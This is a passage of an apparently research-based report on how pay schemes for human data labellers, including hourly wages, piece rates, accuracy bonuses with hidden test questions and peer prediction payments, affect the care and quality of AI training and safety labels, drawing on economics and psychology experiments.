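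Volunteers found 52% of the dips, with a precision of 66%. They used a somewhat different interface, so the comparison with paid workers is rough, but it suggests that unpaid enthusiasts aren't necessarily more careful. However, the volunteers' accuracy fell less as the graphs became harder.

Workers paid for each dip they marked in a graph marked more dips and raised more false alarms. Mao and colleagues point out that such workers needn't be dishonest. When a graph is ambiguous, someone who earns money from dips may think they see more of them. A supplier that paid for each harmful item flagged would probably get the same bias, and a red-teamer paid for each attack has a reason to resubmit one attack with a few words changed.

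For harm labelling, this is about the closest evidence available. Both jobs involve searching through mostly ordinary material for something that is easy to miss, with no immediate penalty for missing it. Choosing between two chatbot answers is less similar. The researchers also limited the most obvious abuses by requiring at least five seconds on each graph, allowing at most eight marks and ending the session after three minutes without activity. Workers also had reputations to protect. A surprising number stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work, some of them because they feared that the client would reject it, which would make it harder to get other jobs. Without those limits and that fear, the gap between task and hourly pay could be larger.

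### Different contracts attract different people

Suppose a supplier switches from task pay to hourly pay and the error rate falls from 20% to 15%. The same people may have become more careful, which is an effort effect. Or the fastest and least careful workers may have left because they could earn more elsewhere, which is a selection effect. A developer with a fixed team will benefit only from an effort effect.

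The planet and envelope experiments mostly measured how pay affected people's effort, rather than who took the job. Mao and colleagues assigned the payment schemes at random, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues told people the pay only after they had said they were available, and nobody then turned the job down. At Safelite, pay affected both, since productivity rose among existing employees as well as new ones.

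Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, designed an experiment to measure the two effects separately. He recruited 3,030 workers on Prolific to type out handwritten text for five minutes, a job that clients often commission to train AI systems. Most of the workers could choose between 3 cents for each correct sentence and a fixed payment, set at random between $1.20 and $21 an hour. A control group was offered only the piece rate. Everyone also received $1 for taking part.

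More people chose the fixed payment when it was higher. Because people received offers at random, the groups should have been equally productive at the start, so any difference in their average output must come from the contracts they ended up with. Herbst estimates that the fixed payment reduced output by 6.4% through its effect on effort.

To measure the selection effect, the researcher compared people who had accepted different offers but ended up on the same terms. After they had chosen, he raised some people's fixed payment to $21 an hour without warning. Among those who got the raise, people who had accepted $3 an hour or less typed sentences worth $5.65 an hour at the piece rate, compared with $7.47 for people who had accepted $10.80 or more. The low offers had attracted slower typists. The raise made no clear difference to how much people typed, which agrees with Mason and Watts's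 finding that more money alone doesn't improve the work.

People who turned down the lowest offers and stayed on the piece rate typed $8.53 worth an hour, which makes the hourly workers in the same groups look about a third less productive. Most of that gap comes from who chose the fixed payment and only a small part from the contract itself, so a supplier could easily misread it. Background checks may not solve the problem, because the pattern remained after Herbst accounted for workers' experience, employment and demographics.

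These results concern quantity. Herbst counted as output all of the roughly 22 sentences people typed on average, though only about 18 were free of errors. Slow typists are usually just less productive, but a labeller may be slow because they read both answers to the end. A fixed wage could therefore attract unusually careful labellers, who would earn little on a piece rate, or people looking for an easy hour. No published study appears to have repeated Herbst's experiment with label quality as the outcome.

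### How hourly pay goes wrong

Hourly workers can stretch the work out. Going slowly gains them only some rest when there are always more tasks, but it also brings in more pay when the tasks are about to run out, so the risk is greater on short projects. The extra idle time among Mao and colleagues' workers and the lower output among Herbst's workers suggest that the problem is real but moderate, at least in short jobs for clients who can reject the work.

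Working from home makes the problem worse, because nobody can see what else the worker is doing. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that employers will rely more on performance pay for people who work at home. Employers can instead use surveillance. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for clients, mentions software such as Hubstaff, which tracks hourly workers' time and helps clients see how they did the work.

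Suppliers also cap the time they will pay for per item, as Telus did for video reviews. A cap lowers the effective hourly rate on items that take longer than the limit, which discourages care on hard ones. Mercor admits that a cap also discourages workers from taking on complex tasks. Workers can still pad their time on easy items. With a ten-minute cap, a worker who needs four minutes for an item can rest for six and be paid for all ten.

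A time limit that cancels all the pay is even worse. At Outlier, workers who exceeded a one-hour limit lost the full hour's pay, so someone still checking a fact after 55 minutes had a strong reason to stop and submit. The union survey's complaints about short task times came from work with limits like these, so they are not evidence that task pay by itself makes work less careful.

A gentler method is to compare workers' times. micro1, a supplier that assigns experts to AI developers, recommends auditing each person's hours against the project average. This should catch someone who bills three hours for a one-hour job. But if slower people start hurrying to avoid attention, the average falls, and a pace that was normal last month looks slow. A supplier could avoid this by basing the expected time on a sample of work that experts have judged careful, and changing it only when the task changes.

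### What suppliers recommend

Suppliers disagree about which contract produces better data, and they have a financial interest in the answer. Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It takes a fixed percentage of what the workers earn, so its income grows when projects need more hours or more expensive people. Mercor itself acknowledges that suppliers may recommend overqualified workers. micro1 also recommends hourly pay, and it bills its clients by the hour.

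Mercor says that workers paid by the task choose the easy items when they can. This would damage a dataset even if every label were perfect, because the hard cases would be missing. micro1 adds that task pay discourages workers from asking questions or rereading the instructions. That is a serious drawback for harm labelling, where the rules can be long and a misunderstanding affects every later item.

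Changing the instructions also changes how much a piece rate pays per hour. At $2 an item, a worker who takes six minutes per item earns $20 an hour. If the developer adds a fact-checking step that takes another three minutes, the worker earns $13.33 an hour, and can get back to $20 by skipping the step. Mercor warns that clients have to keep recalculating their rates for this reason. With hourly pay, clients can add the step without cutting anyone's pay.

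Pareto, another company that sells data annotation, makes the opposite case. *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, an article on its website, argues that task pay rewards efficient experts and prevents "sandbagging", or deliberately slow work. Task pay also makes costs easier to predict and shifts the cost of slow work from whoever pays the workers to the workers. The company says that the expert workers it surveyed strongly preferred task pay, but gives no figures. Even with figures, the preference would be ambiguous, because fast experts would prefer task pay whether their speed came from skill or from cutting corners.

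None of the three companies backs its advice with data comparing the quality of labels under hourly and per-task pay. Mercor says many of the top AI developers it works with have adopted hourly pay, but it names none of them. Even if the claim is true, those developers may have chosen hourly pay because their instructions change every few weeks, rather than because it produces better labels.

Hourly pay also leaves the pressure to hurry in place if the developer still pays the supplier by the task. micro1 says that this mismatch is common, and it sensibly advises clients to ask how the workers are paid. A developer that wants slower, more careful labels may have to change its own contract with the supplier as well. (micro1's proposed solution, a percentage fee on top of hourly wages, is also the arrangement that Mercor uses.)

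The suppliers do agree about some kinds of work. The Pareto article accepts that hourly pay is better for complex, unpredictable or changing tasks, and while workers are still learning. Much safety labelling fits that description. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports hourly pay for such work, and suggests splitting jobs by how easily the employer can measure the results. A supplier could pay by the task for transcription, where it can check the text against the original, and by the hour for difficult judgements about harm. It would need to give the two kinds of work to different people, because someone who did both would have a reason to rush the hourly judgements and get back to the transcription.

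## Do accuracy bonuses and hidden test questions buy care?

An hourly wage stops penalising labellers for thinking, but it doesn't reward them for it. Suppliers can reward care by mixing test questions into the work and paying a bonus to anyone who answers them correctly. On online tasks with checkable answers, accuracy bonuses have raised quality when the bonus was large and trying harder helped. There is much less evidence from AI feedback work. The closest experiment, on safety labels, offered every worker the bonus, so its effect can't be isolated.

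### Paying for effort that nobody sees

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats labelling as a principal-agent problem, in which the annotator chooses a level of commitment, θ, and the company paying them sees only the labels.

In one version of the model, θ is the share of items the annotator judges carefully. In another, θ is the degree of care, and the annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(θ(r(A) − r(B))), where σ is the logistic function and r is an answer's true score. When A scores two points higher, lowering θ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of choosing A from 88% to 73%, and at θ = 0 the chance is 50%.

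The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator passes a test based on n golden questions. If w is the total payment, the two sides get:

annotator's payoff = G(w) − E(θ)

company's payoff = μ(θ) − w

G is what the money is worth to the annotator, E is the burden of the effort on the annotator, and μ is the value of the data to the company. The contract has to meet two conditions. Under the participation condition, the annotator must expect at least as good a payoff from accepting the job as from turning it down. Under the incentive condition, the level of care the company wants must also give the annotator the highest expected payoff.

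Suppose a careful worker gets 95% of test questions right and a careless one gets 60%. Taking care over the whole batch costs the worker 30p of time, and a bonus of 50p goes to anyone who answers all n test questions correctly. Care pays if it raises the expected bonus by more than 30p:

50 × (0.95ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ) > 30

| Test questions | Careful worker passes | Careless worker passes | Expected bonus gained by care |
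|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 60.0% | 17.5p |
| 2 | 90.3% | 36.0% | 27.1p |
| 3 | 85.7% | 21.6% | 32.1p |
| 5 | 77.4% | 7.8% | 34.8p |
| 9 | 63.0% | 1.0% | 31.0p |
| 10 | 59.9% | 0.6% | 29.6p |

Workers have a financial reason to be careful when the test has three to nine questions, but not when it has one, two or ten. With one or two questions, careless workers pass too often by luck, and with ten, careful workers fail too often for the bonus to cover their time. A supplier that went from five questions to ten to make its test more rigorous would therefore remove the financial reason to be careful.

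With nine questions, a careful worker expects a bonus of 31.5p for time worth 30p. That leaves only 1.5p, so the base wage has to make the job worth taking (the participation condition).

### Why more test questions help only slowly

The problem with the ten-question test is that it requires a perfect score. If the supplier instead asks 20 questions and requires at least 16 correct answers, a careful worker passes 99.7% of the time and a careless one about 5%. Taking care then raises a worker's expected bonus by 47p.

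This doesn't fully solve the problem, because workers can choose a level of care between careful and careless. Someone who eases off from 95% accuracy to 90% still passes 95.7% of the time and loses only 2p of expected bonus, so easing off pays if it saves more than 2p worth of time. The supplier can raise the pass mark to 19, which increases the loss to 17p, but then about a quarter of fully careful workers miss the bonus.

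Liu and colleagues' main mathematical result describes this trade-off. They compare the company's payoff with what it would get in an ideal case, where it could set the annotator's commitment directly and had to meet only the participation condition. The real contract falls short because careful annotators sometimes fail through bad luck, and since they dislike risk, the company has to pay them more on average to accept it.

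With an all-or-nothing bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) once n, the number of test questions, is large. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by about 58%. The formula gives only this rate, so a supplier can't use it to work out how large the shortfall is to begin with. If annotators kept their effort fixed, their risk of failing would fall exponentially, and the same fourfold increase could turn a 10% risk into 0.01%. But annotators adjust their effort to the test, and the company has to keep the pass mark close to the standard it wants.

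*How Humans Help LLMs*, the companion paper by Liu and colleagues, shows that pay proportional to the score does better. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so quadrupling the number of questions cuts it by three quarters. No other contract can make it shrink faster. In the example, the supplier could pay 5p for each of the 20 test questions answered correctly. Care would raise the expected payment by 35p, enough to cover its cost, and one unlucky mistake would cost the worker 5p instead of 50p. But careful workers would earn about 95p from the test, so the supplier would probably lower the base wage.

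According to the golden-questions paper, the all-or-nothing bonus still has an advantage because it gives the company clearer control over the level of effort. Suppliers may also prefer it because it is easy to explain.

The quality of the check matters as much as the number of questions. The companion paper assumes that an item passes a check with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is again the share of items judged carefully and c measures how strongly the check responds to care. Each checked item then carries this much information about η:

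c² / (1 − c²η²)

If workers label some items twice and careful workers give the same label both times in 95% of cases, c is 0.9. If an expert instead checks pairs on which 75% of careful people prefer the same answer, c is 0.25. For a worker with η = 0.8, the company would then need about 26 times as many expert-checked items as repeated items to get the same information. On clear pairs, where 95% of careful people agree, it would need about 1.5 times as many.

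This favours bonuses for self-consistency on subjective work. However, such a bonus would pay a worker who always clicks the longer answer more than an honest worker who sometimes changes their mind.

### What makes a good test question

Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for test questions from their theory. The correct answer must be certain, because nobody can tell a considered choice from a guess when careful people split evenly on a pair. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators can spot the tests and take care only on those.

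They propose using a reward model to find suitable questions. The model estimates the probability p that people prefer the first answer, and the company picks the pairs the model is most certain about, which are those with the highest values of 2 × |p − ½|. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. They suggest using a few tens of questions, up to a hundred, and having human experts filter the model's selection.

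They tested this on Prolific with 90 annotators. Each saw nine prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, such as smuggling weapons, and chose the safer of two replies to each. Two of the nine prompts were test questions, and annotators who answered both correctly got a bonus. The base payment was 1 and the bonus 0.5, apparently in pounds (the paper's currency sign is garbled).

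For 45 annotators, the two test questions were ordinary pairs with a very clear answer. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular reply. The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

| Type of test question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

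The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones somewhat better. This helps a supplier decide whose labels to keep, but the evidence is weak. On seven pairs, an 11-point gap is less than one extra correct answer, and the two gaps differ by about a third of an answer.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the instructed questions. One included an instruction to pick a reply that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, although the annotators' task was to choose the safer reply. An annotator who compared the replies carefully but missed the instruction would fail.

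Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary-looking questions may also encourage care, but the experiment didn't test this. Accuracy among workers who passed was about the same in both groups, and no group worked without a bonus. The result is about identifying careful workers rather than making people more careful.

The two requirements are also hard to combine in safety work, because the pairs with the most certain answers tend to be easy. A chatbot would probably get them right too, so these tests do little to catch workers who copy a chatbot's answers. The theory also assumes that test questions come from the same mix as ordinary items, but a supplier that wants to reward people for catching rare harms has to plant extra examples of them.

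### When bonuses raised the quality of online work

Experiments on crowdwork sites can better show whether bonuses change behaviour, because they include workers who weren't offered one. Their results initially seemed to conflict. Harris (2011) asked workers to judge how relevant CVs were. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports that accuracy bonuses in Harris's study improved the judgements and led workers to spend longer on them.

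Shaw, Horton and Chen had less success with bonuses in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (2011), which tested social and financial incentives on a content-analysis task fairly close to labelling. Horton and Shaw's slides, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, list 14 conditions, including bonuses for accuracy, penalties for disagreeing with other workers, appeals to do the right thing and a personal request with a photo. The social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011).

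The two most successful conditions were the penalty for disagreement and a scheme called Bayesian truth serum. This scheme asks workers to predict how others will answer as well as to give their own answer, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The plain accuracy bonus did not clearly improve the work. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses were tiny, at 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. (Whether it matters that the successful scheme was called a penalty is a separate question.)

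Ho and colleagues tried to explain the mixed results. In their main experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had put in an article. Everyone had accepted the job for 50 cents. Some then learned that they would earn another $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those offered no bonus.

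The exact pass mark mattered little within a broad range. In a follow-up, a mark of 25% helped about as much as one of 75%, although the evidence for the 25% mark was weaker. A mark of 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. This fits the worked example, in which demanding perfection from careful but fallible people weakens the incentive.

The size of the bonus mattered more. A bonus of 5 cents had almost no effect, and each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found, though returns diminished once the bonus was large. Ho and colleagues suggest these diminishing returns are why an earlier study found no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents, since even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base payment of 1 cent.

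They also tried the $1 bonus on three other tasks.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per extra minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between 20 pairs of images | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per extra minute | More correct answers |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | No clear effect overall |
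| Transcribing accented speech | No clear link | No clear effect |

Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so there was little left to improve. The speech task left more room for improvement, with accuracy of only 75.4%, but workers probably couldn't make out some of the words because the accent was unfamiliar, and a bonus wouldn't help with that. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work on tasks where effort improves the result. Four tasks are too few to prove this, but the conclusion agrees with a review of 74 laboratory papers that they cite.

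Checking a long answer for one dangerous sentence resembles proofreading, so a bonus would probably help. It would probably help less when a labeller doesn't know whether a chemical recipe is dangerous and has no time to look it up, which is more like struggling with an accent. And if the harm policy is unclear, labellers can't learn which label the company wants by rereading the answer. In these last two cases, a bonus mostly rewards people for knowing or guessing the right label, while training or clearer instructions might improve the labels.

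Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at a fixed wage to see whether people who take longer do better work. Such a pilot is cheap, but people who choose to work slowly may also be more able or conscientious, so the extra time may not be why their work is better. A developer could also give randomly chosen workers more time and a reason to use it, then compare how many planted errors they and the other workers catch.

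### Fear of rejection works like a bonus

The proofreading experiment also complicates comparisons between bonuses and fixed pay, because the risk of having their work rejected by the client apparently motivated workers about as much as a $1 bonus did. Without a bonus, workers who were told that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base payment found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers who had no such guarantee.

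Ho and colleagues add this fear to the usual model of effort. A worker chooses a quality of work, q, to maximise

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c is the cost of producing that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. If the base payment is certain, it gives the worker no reason to improve q. If it isn't, a higher base payment can increase care, because the worker has more to lose.

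That would explain why, in Ho and colleagues' experiment, giving everyone an extra $1 regardless of performance improved proofreading by as much as the conditional bonus did. This result seems to contradict Mason and Watts, who found that higher fixed payments led to more work but not better work. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that their workers didn't know how good their work had to be to be accepted, while workers in earlier studies had easier tasks or fuller instructions. The conditional bonus still cost less, at a total of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

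On many platforms, AI feedback workers already face the threat of non-payment, so a bonus may add less than it would for workers with a secure wage. Guaranteeing pay would be fairer, but quality might fall unless the supplier also gave workers another reason to be careful. However, the proofreading job was brief, and the guarantee made no clear difference to workers who were also offered a bonus.

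### Paying workers to agree with each other

Test questions are no use where nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction schemes instead pay workers according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* notes that clients may not know the task well enough to evaluate the work, and that checking it is a burden even when they do.

The simplest version pays two workers if they give the same answer. This works well when effort leads both to the same correct answer. Ho and colleagues' bonus was partly this kind of scheme, since the target depended on how many mistakes other workers found. But their workers were looking for spelling mistakes, which don't depend on who is checking, while in much preference labelling two careful workers can disagree.

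Suppose most people expect 70% of workers to prefer answer A and 30% to prefer B. A worker who prefers B may take that preference as a sign that B is slightly more popular than expected, say 35%. If matching another worker's answer pays 5p, answering B earns 1.75p on average and answering A earns 3.25p. The worker therefore earns more by guessing the majority's answer than by answering honestly.

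In harm labelling, the minority may also be right. If only one worker in five recognises a phrase as a coded insult, a bonus for agreeing with other workers pays that worker to label it harmless. The developer then sees high agreement on a wrong label.

A scheme called peer truth serum tries to correct this by paying more for a match on an answer that few people were expected to give. It might pay 3p divided by the expected share of workers giving the answer, which is 4.3p for a match on A and 10p for a match on B. The worker who prefers B now expects to earn more by saying so (3.5p) than by switching to A (2.8p). *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* found that peer truth serum could correct biases that many workers shared, which collecting more answers could not do. It also raised accuracy by up to 80%, on tasks where the researchers could measure it.

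The protection for minorities depends on what each worker believes about the others' preferences. If the worker who prefers B still thinks exactly 30% of others do, both answers pay 3p on average and the worker has no financial reason to be honest. If the worker thinks only 20% do, A pays more. Workers who know from experience that colleagues rarely share their judgement are the most likely to earn less by answering honestly, and they may be the people a developer hired for their unusual knowledge.

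Peer truth serum also makes collusion attractive. If all workers agree to answer B on every item, each earns 10p an item without reading anything. The scoring method that Zhang and colleagues proposed for detecting copied chatbot answers protects against this, because it deducts points when workers' answers match on different items. But workers who share a more complicated rule, such as choosing the longer answer, can still match on the items where matching earns points.

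### How workers beat the checks, and how checks fail careful workers

Workers can also collude on test questions. An ordinary item may go to only one or two people, while a test question goes to many, so workers who compare notes can often tell which items are tests. Suppose a supplier has 50 test questions and shows each worker five at random every day. After one day, a chat group of 20 workers would together have seen about 88% of the questions. If the supplier had 1,000 questions, the group would have seen under 10%. Suppliers therefore need to keep adding new questions, which makes the checks more expensive.

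A worker who can recognise the tests doesn't need a shared answer key to earn the bonus. In the earlier example with five test questions, a worker who takes care over all 100 items expects a bonus of 38.7p, or 8.7p after subtracting the cost of care. For a worker who takes care over only the five tests, that cost is 1.5p of time, which leaves 37.2p. The bonus then rewards workers for looking for tests, and their excellent scores give the supplier false confidence in the other 95 labels. Workers may also feel distrusted if they know somebody is trying to catch them out.

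A single wrong answer key can make a careless worker slightly more likely than a careful one to earn the bonus. If the key to one of the five questions is wrong, a worker has to get the other four right and make a mistake on that one. A careful worker does this 4.1% of the time, and a careless worker 5.2%.

Wrong answer keys could be common. If each key had a 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of five-question tests would contain at least one wrong key. Selecting questions with a reward model could produce an error rate near 10% if nobody checked the results, since the model disagreed with the recorded labels on up to 10% of the most certain pairs in most of Liu and colleagues' datasets. But some of those disagreements must be errors in the recorded labels, and expert filtering should remove many of the rest.

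A lower pass mark does much to protect careful workers from errors in the answer key. If a worker needs 16 correct answers out of 20 and one key is wrong, a careful worker still passes about 99% of the time. Pay proportional to the score gives similar protection. Suppliers can also look for questions that their otherwise most accurate workers keep failing, and let workers challenge a result. An expert still has to read each challenged question, because one that good workers often get wrong may have a bad key or may cover a subtle harm that the test should include.

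## When does payment weaken the wish to do a task well?

Many workers already have reasons to be careful, such as pride, curiosity or concern about how the model will behave, and a bonus adds a financial one. But payment or control can also weaken a person's own wish to do something well, an effect called crowding-out. Experiments suggest that this can happen when people were doing the task out of interest or to help, especially if the payment is small. There is little sign of it among people who took a job for the money, as most data workers probably did.

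The multitask model shows how crowding-out would add to the harm from hurrying. In the earlier example, the labeller valued care at m = 0.6 per unit, whatever the pay scheme. Suppose instead that this concern for quality falls as the piece rate, β, rises:

m = 0.6 − 0.1β

With k = 0.5, and for piece rates above about 0.29, the labeller's care is then

b = (m − 0.5β) / 0.75 = 0.8(1 − β)

At a piece rate of 0.4, care is 0.48, compared with 0.53 when concern is fixed. At a piece rate of 1, care drops to zero instead of 0.13. Most of the loss of care still comes from the incentive to hurry. That incentive disappears when the supplier goes back to hourly pay, but the loss of concern may not. If concern (m) stays at 0.5 after the switch, care also stays at 0.5.

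Psychologists and economists have several explanations for why m might fall, and they make different predictions about hourly pay, tiny bonuses and checks.

### Losing the sense of a free choice

The psychologist Edward Deci ran the founding experiments, published in 1971. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes one in which 24 students attended three sessions and assembled three-dimensional shapes into pictured figures, a puzzle most people enjoy. In the second session, half the students earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told these students the money had run out.

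In the middle of the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. The students could read magazines, keep working on the puzzles or do something else. Someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Students who had earned money cut their puzzle time between the two sessions by more than those who had not. With so few students, the difference was only marginally significant.

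Deci also studied two four-person teams of headline writers at a college newspaper. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the team that was never paid kept getting faster, while the other barely improved. Deci took speed as a sign of motivation, although in labelling it might be a sign of a lack of motivation.

His explanation was that people enjoy feeling that they act by choice. If someone pays them for each puzzle, they start to see the money as their reason for doing it, and they lose that reason when the money stops. Praise should do less harm because it tells people they are good at the task without making them feel bought. In a third experiment, students who were told they had done well stayed interested, while those who were told nothing became less interested.

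This theory is more worrying for piece rates than for hourly wages. In follow-up experiments in 1972, students who earned money just for turning up did not lose interest in the puzzles, presumably because the money did not depend on what they did with them. How people deliver a reward may matter too. In *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context*, Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983) tested 96 students on puzzles and concluded that the effect of a reward depends on whether its controlling or its informative side stands out more. On this theory, explaining a missed test question to a labeller is less likely to reduce their interest in the work than deducting pay for it.

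The 1971 results are weak evidence on their own. Ryan and colleagues, who support the theory, call the findings "relatively shaky" and think a journal would probably reject the paper today. The 1971 study also measured whether people carried on after the payments stopped, not how well they worked while being paid. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) cites behaviourist critics who objected that a single round of payment is a poor guide to long-run effects. This is a serious limitation for labelling, where people may receive thousands of payments for similar items.

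### What a bonus reveals about the job

Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) explains crowding-out without assuming that people dislike control. In its model, the employer knows something that the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant the task is or how good the worker is likely to be at it, and the worker tries to guess this from the incentive on offer.

Bénabou and Tirole start with a worker who gains θV from effort at a cost c, where θ is ability and V is the value of success. In a simplified example, θ is a 70% chance of success and V is 10, so the expected gain is 7. The worker thinks the task is equally likely to be easy, with a cost of 4, or hard, with a cost of 8. The expected cost is 6, so the worker makes the effort.

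Now the client offers a bonus of 0.5 for success, and the worker believes that clients offer bonuses only for hard tasks. The expected gain rises to 7.35, but the expected cost rises to 8, so the worker no longer makes the effort. A bonus of 2 would raise the gain to 8.4 and restore the effort. If the client later withdraws the bonus, the gain falls back to 7, but the worker still believes the task is hard and so makes less effort than if the client had never offered a bonus. In this way, incentives can be what Bénabou and Tirole call weak reinforcers in the short run and negative reinforcers in the long run.

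The effect should be strongest on new workers. Someone who has labelled violent videos for six months already knows what the job is like, so they learn little from a new bonus. For a recruit, a premium for "sensitive content" may be the first clue that the material is distressing. The clue may put some people off, but it leaves them better informed, so a supplier shouldn't hide the premium to avoid this effect.

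### When a small payment is worse than none

Gneezy and Rustichini tested how well people performed while they were earning, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a university admissions test, chosen so that the score would depend mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels (about $16) for coming. Depending on their group, they then received either nothing more or an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

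| Payment per correct answer | Average correct answers | Students with no correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 4 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 shekel (about 27 cents) | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels (about 82 cents) | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

The two larger payments improved scores, but the smallest seems to have lowered them. The evidence for that fall is weak, because a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the payment made no difference. Much of the fall comes from students who more or less gave up. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the average was 33.1 without payment and 30.7 with the smallest payment, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

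Individual differences were also large. In a re-analysis quoted by Decision Science News, the median student gave 24 correct answers in the 0.1-shekel group and 37 in the 1-shekel group. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles within the 1-shekel group was just as large.

In the second experiment, high-school students went door to door in pairs, collecting for charity. Thirty pairs heard only about the importance of the cause, 30 were also promised 1% of what they collected, and 30 were also promised 10%. The unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, the 1% pairs 154 and the 10% pairs 219. Nine of the 1% pairs brought back nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. The ten best 1% pairs also collected less than the ten best unpaid pairs, at 316 shekels against 439, so students staying at home doesn't fully explain the lower average.

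Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any payment for results makes people see the situation as a market exchange. In their account, unpaid students did the job because someone had asked them to or because it mattered, while students paid for results considered whether the money was worth the trouble, and 1% was too little. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe a similar interpretation, in which people treat the payment rule as a signal of what the activity is for.

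The multitask model can represent this as a fixed loss. Suppose a labeller on an hourly wage has m = 0.6, and any payment for accuracy, however small, cuts it by 0.1. If the payment is worth s per unit of care, care becomes 0.5 + s. A bonus worth 0.05 lowers care from 0.6 to 0.55, while one worth 0.3 raises it to 0.8. The bonus must be worth more than 0.1 to raise care above its original level.

People who set pay may not expect a small payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students 1 shekel for each correct answer given by a test-taker. Each student could choose a test-taker who earned nothing per answer, or one who earned 0.1 shekels per answer out of the student's own earnings. Forty-six chose to pay. Based on the average scores, they would have received 20.8 shekels each, compared with 28.4 if they had paid nothing.

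### A fine that increased lateness

The same two economists found a similar problem with penalties. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), they recorded how often parents arrived late at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

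| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes the popular explanation that the fine turned the extra childcare into a commodity, so parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now buy the time.

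Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned about the consequences of being late. The contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually exclude their child. Parents could infer from the fine that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The timing fits this explanation, since lateness was no higher in the first week of the fine and then climbed for about a month, as if parents were testing the centres. The explanation also accounts for why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents remembered what they had learned.

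A French city that fined parents for collecting their children late did not see the same rise in lateness. It had consulted parents and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by its cost. The fine also increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could still exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences could explain the result, but the possibility of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation particularly well.

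A labelling supplier could make the Haifa centres' mistake by charging workers 50 cents for each missed test question. Workers who had feared losing the project might conclude that a careless answer costs them only 50 cents. The supplier could prevent this by telling them that repeated failures would still lead to a review or removal from the project.

### Looking greedy and feeling distrusted

Payment can also spoil the impression a person makes by helping. AcaWiki's *Incentives and prosocial behavior* summarises another model by Bénabou and Tirole, in which people help because they care, because they get something for it, or because it improves their reputation. Payment makes a good deed harder to interpret because the helper may have done it for the money. People can also doubt their own motives, which may reduce the pleasure of helping even when nobody is watching.

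Tirole (2009), in *Motivation intrinsèque, incitations et normes sociales*, also discusses how publicity changes the meaning of a helpful act. The charity collectors knew everyone would learn how much each pair had raised. A large total from an unpaid pair looked generous, while one from a pair on commission could look self-interested. This is a second explanation for the fall in the 1% group, and the experiment can't separate it from the market explanation. Reputation probably matters less in ordinary labelling, where few people outside the project know who did the work. It could matter more to a doctor or security researcher who helps test a model under their own name.

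Checking up on people may also weaken their motivation, even when their pay stays the same. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*, describes an experiment in which one person chose how much effort to make for another, who acted as the boss and could set a minimum beforehand. Their interests conflicted, so a boss who expected selfish behaviour did best to set one. Falk and Kosfeld found that setting a minimum reduced people's motivation to perform well, and that most bosses chose not to do it. Most of the people who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

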